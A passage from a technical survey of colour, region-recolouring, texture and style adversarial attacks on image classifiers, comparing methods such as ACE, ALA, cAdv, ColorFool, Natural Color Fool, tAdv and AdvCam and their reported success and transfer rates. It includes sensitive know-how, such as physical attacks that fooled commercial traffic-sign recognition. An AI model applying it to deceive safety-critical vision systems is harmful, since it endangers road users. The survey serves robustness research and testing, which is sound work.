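The combined attack produces this image by darkening both pixels with $c=1-\epsilon_2$ and then adding $\epsilon_1$ to the first. Pixel changes alone can't produce it, because the second pixel has moved by $\epsilon_2x_2$, which is more than $\epsilon_1$. The global rule alone can't either, because the second pixel requires $c=1-\epsilon_2$, which leaves the first pixel too dark by $\epsilon_1$. For example, with $\epsilon_1=0.03$ and $\epsilon_2=0.1$, the combined attack can change the pixels (0.5, 0.8) to (0.48, 0.72). The second pixel moves by 0.08, which is more than $\epsilon_1$, and the global rule would need a different factor for each pixel, 0.96 and 0.9.

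A colour mapping more flexible than multiplication by one factor could shift 0.5 and 0.8 by different amounts. The argument still works for two pixels of exactly the same colour, since any colour mapping keeps them equal. Suppose the mapping moves both by more than $\epsilon_1$ and the pixel attack then slightly alters one of them. A mapping alone could not have made the two pixels differ, and a small pixel change alone could not have moved the unaltered pixel so far from its original colour.

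The theorem concerns which images an attacker can reach, not how many of them a model misclassifies. The combination cannot lower the undefended ResNet-32's accuracy further, because pixel changes of up to 8/255 had already reduced it to 0%. It matters for models adversarially trained against pixel changes, which classify more images correctly under the pixel attack alone.

### Curves from photo editing

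Photo editors often change colours with a curve that converts each input level of a channel into an output level. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *Adversarial Color Enhancement*, turned this tool into an attack, ACE. They divide the levels from 0 to 1 into $K$ equal pieces. If $x$ falls in piece $k$, its new level is

$$F_\theta(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\theta_i+\big(Kx-(k-1)\big)\theta_k,\qquad 0\le\theta_i\le1,\quad \sum_i\theta_i=1.$$

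Each $\theta_i$ is the amount by which the curve rises over piece $i$. If they all equal $1/K$, the image doesn't change. With four pieces and rises of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, a level of 0.3 lies a fifth of the way through piece 2, so it becomes 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.46. The curve always runs from 0 to 1 and never falls, so a pixel with more red than another can't end up with less.

ACE minimizes a Carlini and Wagner loss plus a penalty, $\lambda\sum_i(\theta_i-1/K)^2$, that keeps the curve near the original. The standard settings are $K=64$, $\lambda=5$ and up to 500 gradient steps. With these settings, the attack took about two seconds per image when run in batches. Without the penalty, the attack succeeds more often, but the colours become unrealistic.

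ACE seems to adjust 192 numbers, with a separate curve for each RGB channel. Zhao and colleagues count $K$ in total, but Zhao (2020), in a workshop entry that uses the same filter, says that it processes the three channels independently. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *ALA*, also complain of green skies and purple rivers in ACE's images. If all three channels shared one rising curve, a blue sky couldn't turn green, because a pixel with more blue than green would never end up with more green than blue.

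ACE caused Inception v3 to mislabel 93.2% of 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, compared with 79.3% for ReColorAdv. But ACE also changed the images more, with an average $L_2$ change of 40.6, compared with 18.9 for ReColorAdv. With looser limits, ReColorAdv had an average change of 47.5 and succeeded 89.2% of the time. Much of ACE's lead therefore came from its larger changes.

With a penalty, a tester also has no fixed limit to report. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space*, replaced the penalty with a bound and named the new version AdvCF. The attack keeps each $\theta_i$ between $1/K$ and $\epsilon/K$ before dividing by their sum, so the steepest piece of the curve can be at most $\epsilon$ times as steep as the flattest. This bound is exact but allows large changes. With $\epsilon=16$, the most extreme curve moves a middle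 level of 0.5 up to 16/17, or from about 128 to 240 on the 0 to 255 scale. With $\epsilon=8$ and 50 steps, AdvCF reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 95.6% to 7.1%.

To compare several attacks more fairly, the researchers adjusted them until their images transferred to other models about equally well. ReColorAdv then fooled Inception v3 90.0% of the time, and AdvCF fooled it 88.7% of the time. The researchers also asked paid workers which of two altered versions of a photograph they would rather share on social media. On 222 photographs, the workers preferred ReColorAdv's version to AdvCF's 67.1% of the time. Many of ReColorAdv's pictures looked faded, which Zhao and colleagues attributed to its tighter limits on colour than on lightness. That explanation does not hold if the cap on the colour axes is actually 12 units, not 3.

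Most of the failures came from AdvCF's search rather than from strong filtering alone. Two popular Instagram filters lowered a classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 86.2% and 87.8%. When AdvCF searched for curves that imitated the same two styles, accuracy fell to 8.7% and 8.5%.

### Changing only the lightness

Huang and colleagues avoid unnatural colours, such as green skies, by changing only lightness. Their attack, ALA, converts the image to CIELAB, applies a 64-piece curve to the lightness channel and leaves the two colour channels unchanged. They argue that people accept unusual lighting more readily than unusual colours because the number and strength of lights vary so much in real scenes.

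ALA fooled ResNet-50 on 84.33% of its ImageNet photographs when its curve could only rise. Huang and colleagues wanted a higher success rate, so they let the curve fall as well, which raised the rate to 94.24%. Also starting the search from a random curve raised it to 99.04%. Where the curve falls, the lighter of two pixels can come out darker. After these changes, many of the pictures were too bright or too dark, or had large areas of nearly uniform lightness.

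The final version also keeps the new lightness between the lowest and highest values in the original picture, and its loss penalizes nearly flat pieces of the curve, because a flat piece turns different shades into one. This version succeeded on 97.53% of the photographs. Its images scored 0.124 on LPIPS, an automatic measure of how different two pictures look, compared with 0.195 without the two constraints and 0.297 for ACE (lower is closer to the original).

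ALA can't perfectly separate lightness from colour when the colours are vivid. If it raised the lightness of pure blue from 32 to 60 and kept the other two CIELAB coordinates, ordinary RGB couldn't represent the resulting colour, so the conversion back would have to change it.

Huang and colleagues also tried the attack on real objects. They photographed each object, ran a simpler version of ALA with 16 pieces, rearranged the lights until the scene resembled the altered picture, and took another photograph. This worked on 80% of 50 objects. In one case, darker shadows around a cup changed the label. They don't report how often a random change of lighting would have done the same, so it is hard to tell how much the attack contributed.

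### Parameters, gradients and visible faults

| Method | Adjustable numbers | Search | Typical visible faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift | 2 | Up to 1,000 random tries, labels only | Green skies, purple grass, grey or garish pictures |
| ReColorAdv | 49,152 in CIELUV, 46,875 in RGB | 300 gradient steps | Faded pictures, local patches of odd colour |
| ACE | 64 per curve | Up to 500 gradient steps | Unnatural colours across whole objects |
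| ALA | 64 | 100 gradient steps | Over- or underexposure, areas of flat lightness |

Extra parameters help only if the attacker has a good way to search them. When Zhao and colleagues gave ACE's curve more pieces, the gradient search improved but a random search got worse. They attribute the worse result to the size of the space, which makes it infeasible for a random search to find the few curves that work. Averaging probably contributes too. If an attacker draws the rises of 64 pieces at random and scales them to add up to 1, the high and low ones largely cancel out, leaving the curve close to a straight line. The typical shift at the middle level is then only about 9 steps of 255, compared with more than 30 for a curve of four pieces.

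The hue and saturation search, which adjusts two numbers with no cap on the change, can reduce accuracy nearly as much as ReColorAdv, which adjusts 49,152 numbers under a cap. Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 5.7% for the search and 3.0% for ReColorAdv, although the two were tested on different networks. ReColorAdv's extra numbers and use of gradients mainly make the change less conspicuous. For a first test of an ordinary model, the simple search takes little computation and needs no access to the model's internals.

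An attacker without access to the target model's gradients can also run ACE or ALA on a substitute model and hope that the resulting images fool the target. In Huang and colleagues' tests, images made against ResNet-50 fooled DenseNet-121 41.0% of the time with ACE and 28.6% with ALA. Zhao and colleagues reported only 13.2% for ACE between the same two architectures, counting photographs to which both models originally gave the same label. The two groups used different photographs, and ACE's strength depends on its settings, so an attack's transfer rate in one paper is a poor guide to its success in another test.

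## Recolouring chosen regions

A colour mapping recolours a blue car and the blue sky above it together, although people accept a recoloured car much more readily than a recoloured sky. An umbrella can be almost any colour, while skin and sky come in only a few. An attacker who can tell these regions apart can make large changes where many colours are plausible and leave the rest of the picture alone. Automating this requires knowing which colours suit which region. Researchers have taken that knowledge from a network that colours black-and-white photographs, from a short list written by hand, and from a large collection of labelled scenes.

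### Steering a colourization network

A colourization network receives only the lightness of a photograph and predicts natural colours for it. The one that Zhang et al. published in 2017 also accepts hints, which are the correct colours at a few points, and a mask that gives their positions. The attack cAdv, which Bhattad, Chong and colleagues introduced in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, feeds a photograph's own lightness $X_L$ through this network $C$ and passes the recoloured picture to the classifier $F$. It then adjusts the hints $X_{ab}$ and the mask $M$:

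$$M^*,X_{ab}^*=\arg\min_{M,\,X_{ab}}J\big(F(C(X_L,X_{ab},M)),\,t\big).$$

$J$ is a loss that decreases as the classifier becomes more confident in the chosen wrong label $t$. The attacker needs gradients from both networks, so this is a white-box attack. The attack stops when the classifier returns $t$ and its confidence changes by no more than 0.05 from one step to the next.

The colourization network has learned to keep colours fairly even within an object and change them at its outline. Its output therefore differs from the original in smooth patches, without the speckle of ordinary pixel attacks. The differences are large. With the standard settings, the biggest channel change in a picture averaged about 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 114 out of 255.

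Bhattad and colleagues also tried changing the network's weights without hints. This was easier to optimize but produced unrealistic colours, because it overwrote what the network had learned about plausible colours. The green golf-cart tint came from this version.

To find the regions where colour is ambiguous, they use the network's own uncertainty. For each pixel the network gives a probability $p_c$ to every possible colour $c$, and the entropy

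$$H=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$$

is low when one colour dominates. Suppose the network gives a road pixel a 95% chance of being grey and a 5% chance of being brown. The entropy is 0.20. If it considers ten colours equally likely for an umbrella, the entropy is 2.30.

The attack slightly blurs the photograph's colours, sorts the pixels by colour into eight clusters and averages the entropy in each. It then takes 50 hints from the $k$ clusters with the lowest averages, so that the road starts out grey and the umbrella's colour can change. The clusters depend only on colour, not position, which can cause mistakes. A grey umbrella on a grey road would probably fall into the same cluster as the road and get the same average.

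The hints are also only a starting point, which the attack then alters. Zhao and colleagues, who developed the colour-curve attack AdvCF, point out that cAdv does not bound the colour change. The attacker can control the change only through the number and placement of the hints.

Taking hints from more clusters keeps the picture closer to its original colours but leaves the attack fewer options. The average $L_2$ change fell from 0.098 with $k=2$ clusters to 0.059 with $k=8$. Bhattad and colleagues report that with more clusters, the images fooled other classifiers less often and were less likely to remain adversarial after compression, although people found them somewhat more realistic. They settled on $k=4$.

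The number of hints hardly affects success on the attacked model. On ResNet-50, the attack reached the chosen label 99.78% of the time with 25 or 50 hints and 99.44% with 100. With 500 hints, the pictures often looked unrealistic, because the search has to match hundreds of original colours while still pushing the classifier towards the wrong label, and it ends up with odd colours that are a compromise between the two.

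The attack also produces blobs that differ from their surroundings in colour but not in lightness. Such blobs are rare in photographs, where most colour changes occur along edges, and Bhattad and colleagues suspect that they help to fool the classifier. The blobs can also cross an object's border. Where an object and its background are equally light, only the hints indicate the outline to the network, so one colour can run into the other.

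The main test used correctly classified photographs from ten quite different ImageNet classes. cAdv produced the chosen label in 99.72% of cases on ResNet-50 with $k=1$ and 99.78% with $k=4$, and in at least 99.83% on DenseNet-121 and VGG19. The random hue and saturation search had a success rate of only 1.20% on ImageNet, far below its rate on CIFAR-10, where there were nine possible wrong labels instead of 999.

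cAdv was much less successful when its images were transferred to other models. Images made against ResNet-50 fooled DenseNet-121 28.6% of the time and VGG19 31.0% of the time, compared with 16.5% and 11.0% for the Carlini and Wagner attack. Between the other pairs of these models, cAdv's rate ranged from 18% to 29%. The paper does not make clear whether the second model had to return the chosen label or any wrong label, which would be far easier to achieve.

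### Fixed ranges for sky, plants and water

Shamsabadi objects that cAdv removes all of a photograph's colour before recolouring it, which can badly distort the picture if the hints are poor. But he describes cAdv as retraining the colourization network for each image, the version Bhattad and colleagues had themselves found unrealistic. He also made no direct comparison, because the cAdv code wasn't available at the time.

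ColorFool starts from the existing colours and shifts them. A segmentation network first assigns each pixel to one of 150 kinds of region. The attack groups some of these into four sensitive categories and treats everything else as free. It shifts only the two colour coordinates of CIELAB, $a$ (green to red) and $b$ (blue to yellow), and leaves lightness unchanged. The permitted shifts depend on the lowest and highest values already in the region:

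| Region | Shift in $a$ | Shift in $b$ | Result of a full shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 0 | No change |
| Plants | $-128-a_{\min}$ to $-a_{\max}$ | $-b_{\min}$ to $127-b_{\max}$ | Greens and yellows |
| Sky, water | $-128-a_{\min}$ to $-a_{\max}$ | $-128-b_{\min}$ to $-b_{\max}$ | Greens and blues |
| Everything else | −127 to 128 | −127 to 128 | Any colour |

If a lawn has $a$ between −40 and −10 and $b$ between 20 and 45, its $a$ values may shift by −88 to +10 and its $b$ values by −20 to +82. The ranges restrict hue but hardly restrict vividness, so the lawn can turn fluorescent green but not purple. The ranges for sky are based on daytime colours. If a sunset has $a$ between 10 and 40 and $b$ between 20 and 60, the smallest full shift is 40 units towards green and 60 towards blue.

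On try $n$ of a maximum $N$, the program draws new random shifts, multiplies them by $n/N$ and checks whether the label has changed. Like the hue and saturation search, it needs only the label. Shamsabadi doesn't state $N$. The fiftieth try applies 5% of the drawn shift if $N$ is 1,000 but half of it if $N$ is 100, so two testers who both report success after 50 queries may have shifted the colours by very different amounts. In 500 runs on each of 13 ImageNet photographs, the median number of tries was low for the photographs on which the attack always succeeded, and most runs on a given photograph ended with the same wrong label.

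ColorFool tries to cause a misclassification without targeting a particular wrong label. Shamsabadi defines the success rate as the share of all images whose label changes, including those the model had already misclassified. On 3,000 ImageNet photographs, the success rate was 91.7% against ResNet-50, 93.4% against ResNet-18 and 99.5% against AlexNet, an older and much less accurate network. On CIFAR-10 and a set of scene photographs, it was at least 95.9% against all three networks.

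The protected ranges lower the attack's success rate only slightly. A version without them, which shifts every region at random, succeeded against ResNet-50 on 94.8% of the ImageNet photographs, about three percentage points more.

ColorFool's images transfer less well than those of the simpler hue and saturation search. Images made against ResNet-50 changed ResNet-18's label 34.8% of the time and AlexNet's 59.2%, compared with 54.0% and 76.9% for the simpler search. Shamsabadi attributes the gap to the simpler search's large changes across the whole picture, including regions where people are sensitive to colour. Recolouring those regions can't explain much of the gap, because ColorFool without its protected ranges recolours them too and reached only 36.2% and 60.8%. The size of the change is a likelier cause. The simpler search can pick any hue on its first try, while ColorFool starts with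 tiny shifts and stops as soon as the label changes, so its images only just fool the first model and are less likely to fool another.

Segmentation errors are visible in the image because neighbouring regions get different colour shifts. If the segmentation network misses a person, the skin can take on any colour. If it draws an outline a few pixels too wide, a strip of background changes with the object and leaves a coloured fringe. As printed, the formula gives all unprotected regions the same shift, so a red umbrella can't change colour unless the brown wall behind it does too.

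*Segmentation based adversarial color attack* also relies on a segmentation network, but varies the strength of the colour change from region to region.

### Borrowing colours from labelled scenes

In *Natural Color Fool*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) criticize ColorFool's four categories as based on its authors' intuition, and note that the unprotected areas often end up with distorted colours. They replace the hand-written list with a library of colour distributions built from ADE20K, a collection of scene photographs annotated with 150 kinds of region. For each kind, they sort the examples by colour into 20 groups and take the colour distribution of one example from each group, giving 3,000 distributions in total.

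To attack a photograph, the program segments it, draws one distribution at random for each kind of region and mixes them in proportion to area. If the sky fills 70% of the picture and a car 30%, the target is 70% sky colours and 30% car colours. The program then recolours the photograph in CIELAB so that its average colour and the spread around it match the target:

$$x'=T(x-\mu_x)+\mu_H,\qquad T\,\Sigma_x\,T^\top=\Sigma_H.$$

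Here $\mu_x$ and $\mu_H$ are the average colours of the photograph and the target, and $\Sigma_x$ and $\Sigma_H$ are their covariance matrices, which describe how much each of the three coordinates varies and how much they vary together. $T$ is a 3 × 3 matrix. With a single coordinate, it would be the target's standard deviation divided by the photograph's. If the photograph's $a$ values have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 10, and the target's have a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 20, then $T$ is 2, and a pixel at 15 moves to 2 × (15 − 5) + 25 = 45. With three coordinates, many matrices satisfy the condition, and Yuan and colleagues use the one that moves the colours least overall.

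The method chooses colours by region but recolours every pixel with the same matrix and average, 12 numbers in all, so the blue car and the blue sky still change together. A region may not receive the colours that the program drew for it, because only the mixture has to match. This may help to explain how colours from real photographs produced the unnaturally red lizard, and why Fazlija and colleagues' raters scored the attack's images so low. The method also changes lightness, which cAdv and ColorFool are designed to keep.

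A segmentation error only makes the target less suitable and can't leave a coloured fringe around an object. When Yuan and colleagues replaced their segmentation network with two others, the attack's success rate against ResNet-18 fell from 92.9% to 91.0% and 89.9%, and its transfer rate to ResNet-50 fell from 66.7% to 62.0% and 61.1%.

The attack searches on a substitute model and sends no queries to the model under attack. In each of ten rounds, it draws 50 targets, keeps the one that gives a wrong label the greatest lead over the right one, and takes 15 gradient steps that may change each entry of $T$ by up to 0.2. For a pixel 40 units lighter than average, a change of 0.2 in the entry that links lightness to $a$ would shift $a$ by 8 units. After 500 trial recolourings and 150 gradient steps, the attack returns the best result.

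Yuan and colleagues removed parts of this search to measure what each contributed. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, with Inception v3 as the substitute. These are the percentages of images with any wrong label:

| Search | Inception v3 (substitute) | ResNet-50 (target) |
|---|---|---|
| None, unaltered images | 19.2 | 7.5 |
| One random draw | 27.3 | 24.2 |
| Best of 50 draws | 51.6 | 33.0 |
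| Ten rounds, no gradient steps | 66.1 | 39.1 |
| One round with gradient steps | 70.5 | 39.7 |
| Full search | 83.8 | 47.7 |

A single random draw more than triples ResNet-50's error rate, and the full search almost doubles it again. Without the library, the gradient steps start from the original colours, and transfer to ResNet-50 is only 14.2%. Most of the improvement comes from the first 30 kinds of region. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that 20 fixed distributions may not cover all the colours an object can have.

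### Which attack transfers best

Yuan and colleagues also ran the other colour attacks on the same 1,000 photographs. This table gives the percentage of wrong labels when they attacked ResNet-18. ViT-S and DeiT-S are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and are designed quite differently from the convolutional networks in the other columns.

| Attack | ResNet-18 (attacked) | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | ViT-S | DeiT-S |
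|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, unaltered images | 16.1 | 11.4 | 7.5 | 13.3 | 5.8 |
| Hue and saturation shift | 93.4 | 46.9 | 37.0 | 44.5 | 22.2 |
| ColorFool | 93.0 | 27.8 | 22.9 | 35.5 | 9.2 |
| cAdv | 100.0 | 40.8 | 41.2 | 34.4 | 30.4 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.9 | 72.1 | 66.7 | 53.0 | 32.8 |

An attack counted as successful if the model gave any wrong label, and the rates include images that the model already got wrong before the attack. ColorFool's 9.2% on DeiT-S is therefore only 3.4 points above that model's error rate on unaltered images. Natural Color Fool has much higher rates than the other attacks on the convolutional networks, but its rate on DeiT-S is barely higher than cAdv's. When ViT-S was the attacked model, cAdv did better on DeiT-S, with 32.8% against Natural Color Fool's 25.9%. Attacking ResNet-18, VGG-19 and MobileNet-v2 together raised Natural Color Fool's rate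 to 71.6% on ResNet-50 and 37.0% on DeiT-S.

Natural Color Fool also changes pictures much more than cAdv does. In *ObjectAdv*, Zhao, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran both attacks against ResNet-50 and measured the results with SSIM, an automatic score of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images. cAdv's images averaged 0.83 and Natural Color Fool's averaged 0.32.

They then counted only successes on images that passed a quality filter. Across six models, including the attacked one, Natural Color Fool's average success rate dropped from 54.6% to 0.8%, and cAdv's from 42.1% to 32.8%. They conclude that earlier attacks transfer mostly because of unreasonable distortion.

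The filter can't support that conclusion for colour attacks. It required a PSNR above 22 decibels, and PSNR depends only on the average squared difference between pixels. The threshold limits the root-mean-square change to about 20 on the 255-step scale, so the filter is effectively an $L_2$ bound. A flawless repainting of a large red car would fail it. A second filter, which left Natural Color Fool with 0.2%, used FID. But FID compares sets of images, and the paper doesn't explain how a single image could pass or fail.

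A better filter would score whether the colours suit the content. *Semantic Color Naturalness Breaker* (2026) uses such a score in attacking colourization networks. Its method alters pictures so that the networks give them implausible colours, and the score measures how far the output departs from the colours expected for the content. For one network, BigColor, the attack raised the score from 1.26 to 3.05. Nobody appears to have applied this score to attacks on classifiers yet.

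### From recolouring to regenerating

Several attacks from 2025 and 2026 use diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. These attacks can change texture and fine detail as well as colour. *TRAIL* (2025) reports better transfer than cAdv, ColorFool and Natural Color Fool. *NatADiff* (2025) argues that Natural Color Fool transfers less well because it can alter only the colours of an existing photograph, while a diffusion model can produce any image that fools the substitute.

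ObjectAdv is closer to region recolouring because it changes only the object in the photograph. It locates the object without a separate segmentation network, using the diffusion model's internal maps of how strongly each word of the text prompt influences each part of the picture. The map for the object's name shows where the object is. The attack alters that area during the last five of 50 diffusion steps and smooths the edge so that the object blends into the background. When used against ResNet-50, it produced a wrong label on 99.2% of images. It transferred less well than Natural Color Fool to VGG-19 (55.5% against 72.2%) but better to Swin-B, a vision transformer (40.8% against 26.8%).

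Zhao, Liang and colleagues also varied the region while keeping the rest of the attack the same. Success against ResNet-50 was 99.5% when the attack could change the whole image, 96.2% when the region came from a general-purpose segmentation tool and 84.6% when it was random. Measured by FID, the altered images were closest to the originals when the attack used its own map of the object (26.79) and furthest when it could change the whole image (39.56). As with ColorFool's protected ranges, restricting the attack to a well-chosen region reduced its success very little.

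## Altering texture and style

A small patch is enough to recognize fur, brick or woven cloth, because the same kinds of detail repeat across the surface. To change texture, an attacker needs a description of those details that ignores their positions. Most attacks take this description from style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the style of another picture, such as a painting. *Scheduled Style Injection* (2026) credits Gatys et al. with the central idea that correlations between a network's responses capture style, while the responses themselves capture layout.

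### Gram matrices

Each layer of a convolutional network produces a set of feature maps, and each map shows how strongly one learned pattern appears at every position in the image. The layer's Gram matrix multiplies every pair of maps position by position and adds up the products:

$$G_{ij}=\sum_p f_i(p)\,f_j(p).$$

Suppose one map responds to vertical lines and another to orange, and that the pictures have only four positions.

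| Picture | Lines | Orange | Lines × lines | Lines × orange | Orange × orange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 0, 2, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 2, 0, 2, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 8 | 0 | 2 |

A and B have the same Gram matrix although their orange lines are in different places. C has as many lines and as much orange, but none of its lines are orange, so one entry drops to zero.

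*Heuristic Style Transfer for Real-Time, Efficient Weather Attribute Detection* (2026) treats the loss of position as a weakness and adds matrices for local areas. The survey *Style Transfer* (2025) describes a method that needs less computation because it compares only the mean and standard deviation of each map. For a layer with 512 maps, it uses 1,024 numbers instead of a matrix with 262,144 entries. It could not distinguish A from C, though, because each map contains the same values in both.

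### tAdv: adding another image's texture

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* introduced the texture attack tAdv and the recolouring attack cAdv. For tAdv, the attacker chooses a photograph, a wrong label and a second image that supplies the texture. A pretrained VGG19 measures texture in both images.

The attack correlates maps from different layers. It takes maps from five depths of VGG19 and pairs each depth with the next. Deeper maps have fewer positions, so it enlarges them to match (the $\mathcal U$ below):

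$$G^{m,n}_{ij}=\sum_p f^m_i(p)\,\mathcal{U}f^n_j(p).$$

For example, a coarse map with values (3, 0) enlarges to (3, 3, 0, 0). Its correlation is 12 with a fine map of (2, 2, 0, 0) and 6 with a fine map of (2, 0, 0, 2). Multiplying either fine map by itself gives 8, so a matrix from that layer alone would not show that their details cluster differently inside the larger pattern. Bhattad and colleagues found that correlations across layers produced more natural pictures and made the amount of texture easier to control.

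The attack then changes the pixels of the photograph $x'$ to minimize

$$\alpha\sum_{(m,n)}\frac{1}{C^2}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\big(G^{m,n}_{ij}(x')-G^{m,n}_{ij}(s)\big)^2}{\mathrm{std}\big(G^{m,n}(x')\big)}+\beta J(F(x'),t).$$

Here $s$ is the texture source, $C$ is the number of maps in the deeper layer, and $J$ is the same loss as in cAdv, with $t$ as the chosen label. Dividing by the spread of the photograph's own correlations is meant to restrain the change. In the standard setting, $\alpha$ is 250 and $\beta$ is 0.001.

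tAdv omits the content term that ordinary style transfer uses to preserve the layout, and if it runs for too long the photograph starts to look like a painting. Bhattad and colleagues therefore stop it after 14 steps of L-BFGS, an optimizer that uses recent gradients to estimate how the loss curves. In a longer version, they run up to three rounds of 14 steps and stop after the first round that leaves the classifier more than 90% confident in the chosen label.

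The attack took its texture from one of three sources: any random image, a random image of the target class, or the image of the target class whose network features were closest to the photograph's. ResNet-50 assigned the target label 99.67%, 99.72% and 97.99% of the time, respectively. The closest image succeeded slightly less often but produced the most realistic pictures, because its texture statistics already resembled the photograph's and the attack had less to change. Random images left visible artefacts.

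### How much the texture contributes

An unrelated texture worked as well as one from the target class, so it is doubtful that the borrowed texture causes the label to change. tAdv can alter any pixel, has full access to the model and includes a term that rewards the chosen label. Ordinary pixel attacks with the same access also succeed nearly every time.

Setting $\beta$ to zero removes that term and leaves only the texture. The chosen label then appeared in 25.00% of cases with a texture weight of 250, 99.61% with 500, 98.55% with 750 and 95.92% with 1,000. The last three figures are identical, to two decimal places, to those for $\beta=0.0001$, but at a weight of 250 that setting gave 99.88%. One row may be a copying error, so the result needs repeating before it can count as strong evidence that texture alone can determine a label.

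*Unrestricted Adversarial Samples Based on Non-semantic Feature Clusters Substitution* (2022) also describes an attack whose loss contains only style and content terms. When the style source was zebra stripes, images were likely to be labelled as frogs. Texture alone can evidently mislead a model, but the wrong label need not be the class the texture came from.

A heavier texture weight or a longer run changes the photograph more and adds little success. These are the results against ResNet-50 with the nearest image as the source:

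| Texture weight | Rounds | Chosen-label success | $L_2$ change | Largest channel change, in steps of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 | 99.00% | 0.041 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 99.88% | 0.056 | 60 |
| 250 | up to 3 | 100% | 0.061 | 66 |
| 1,000 | up to 3 | 100% | 0.080 | 80 |

The paper gives success rates of both 97.99% and 99.00% for the lightest setting, in different tables. Quadrupling the weight raised success by less than two percentage points from either figure. It also made the $L_2$ change over a third larger, and people found the results slightly less realistic. With $\beta=0.0001$, the heavier weight lowered success from 99.88% to 95.92%.

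Images made against ResNet-50 fooled DenseNet-121 24.5% of the time and VGG19 34.8% of the time. The attack uses VGG19's features to measure texture, so the second figure is not an independent test of transfer. That may not explain the whole gap, since cAdv also did somewhat better on VGG19. *TRAIL* judges these earlier semantic attacks strong with full access to the model but weak without it.

Liang and Xiao (2023) argue in *StyLess* that an attack transfers less well to other models if it relies on style. They varied the style statistics inside the substitute model so that ordinary small-change attacks could not depend on them, and the attacks transferred better. This suggests that different texture details mislead different models.

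### Adversarial camouflage

Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, use style to hide a large change. Their attack, AdvCam, can make an altered stop sign look stained, snow-covered or faded. It minimizes

$$L_s+L_c+L_m+\lambda L_{adv}.$$

The style loss $L_s$ compares the image's Gram matrices with those of a reference picture, such as a photograph of rust, at every convolutional layer of the network used to measure style. The content loss $L_c$ keeps the deeper features close to the original's. The smoothness loss $L_m$ penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels, and $L_{adv}$ rewards a wrong label. A mask restores everything outside the chosen region after each step. The attacker picks the region and the style by hand and can leave out the content loss if the region is small and contains nothing important.

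The altered region does not have to touch the object being classified. In one example, an altered price tag made a classifier label a revolver as toilet tissue. In another, altered posters on a wall made a classifier label a minivan parked in front of the wall as a traffic light.

In a test on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, Duan and colleagues varied the altered region from 40 × 40 to 120 × 120 pixels. Enlarging it raised the success rate by up to 40%, while increasing $\lambda$ raised it by up to 20%. A larger region also gives a viewer more to notice.

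A comparison of AdvCam with other attacks used 150 photographs from five classes, with each class assigned a wrong label to aim for, such as "robin" for an ashcan. Each attack made its images using one VGG-19, the substitute, and was tested on a separately trained VGG-19, the target. AdvCam produced 122 successful images (81%). An ordinary attack that could change each pixel's colour channels by up to 16 steps out of 255 produced 132, and a conspicuous circular patch produced 101.

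The researchers then showed the successful images one at a time to 130 people, who called AdvCam's images "natural and realistic" 80.7% of the time, compared with 77.3% for the pixel attack and 19.0% for the patch. Each figure has a margin of about 1.5 points, so the first two are too close to rank. The test included no untouched photographs for comparison.

A printed pattern also has to work from different angles and distances and in different light. While optimizing it, AdvCam applies random rotations, changes of size, colour shifts and backgrounds, and its objective uses the worst case instead of the usual average. Duan and colleagues printed their patterns on A4 or A3 paper and took 20 photographs of them with a phone from various positions. The classifier labelled a piece of imitation bark "street sign", a jersey with a Pikachu logo "Irish terrier", and a street sign with three different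 kinds of stain "barbershop". The pixel attack worked on the bark only when it could change colour channels by up to 128 steps, and it failed on the jersey even then. The paper shows that printed camouflage can work but not how often, because it reports no success rate over the photographs.

### Traffic signs and diffusion models since 2025

Later work on traffic signs does report success rates. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that a patch over a sign's number or arrow is bound to attract attention, since drivers look there first. They use a segmentation tool to find the sign's border and train a network to generate a patch for it, with losses that push the patch to match the sign's colour, texture and spatial frequencies. The attack succeeded up to 90% of the time, though an average would be more useful to a tester than this best result.

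*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes DiffSign, an attack that generates a sign's appearance with a text-to-image diffusion model and lets the attacker customize the style. It succeeded 83.3% of the time on average across different angles, distances, lighting conditions and sign types. It also fooled the commercial sign-recognition systems of two car brands in 97% of attempts. This is better evidence of a practical risk than success on a research model, although the commercial test covered only two types of sign.

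Many newer attacks on ordinary photographs use a diffusion model instead of Gram matrices. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, describes DiffAttack, which converts a photograph into the diffusion model's internal representation and adjusts that representation until the classifier fails. To preserve the picture's structure, DiffAttack keeps the model's self-attention, which records how parts of the picture relate to one another, close to the original. Because such an attack changes more than texture, its success rate doesn't measure how well the classifier handles texture alone. Researchers have also used texture attacks on systems other than classifiers. *Tex3D* (2026) altered the surfaces of objects in simulated robot tasks and raised one control model's failure rate from 15.6% to 95.8%, compared with 24.6% for random noise.

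### Sharpening the texture already there

An attacker can also exaggerate a photograph's own texture. Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro (2020), in *EdgeFool*, split the picture into a smooth version and the fine detail left over. They then amplify the detail in the CIELAB lightness channel and leave the two colour channels alone. A detail of $d$ lightness units becomes

$$100\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-15d/100}}-0.5\right).$$

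A detail of 2 units becomes 7.4, and one of 10 units becomes 31.8. The formula is fixed, so the attack adjusts the split between the smooth version of the photograph and its detail. For each photograph, a small network learns a smooth version close to the output of a standard smoothing filter, but slightly different, so that the sharpened result fools the classifier. Training stops when the label is wrong and the smooth version differs from the filter's output by less than a threshold.

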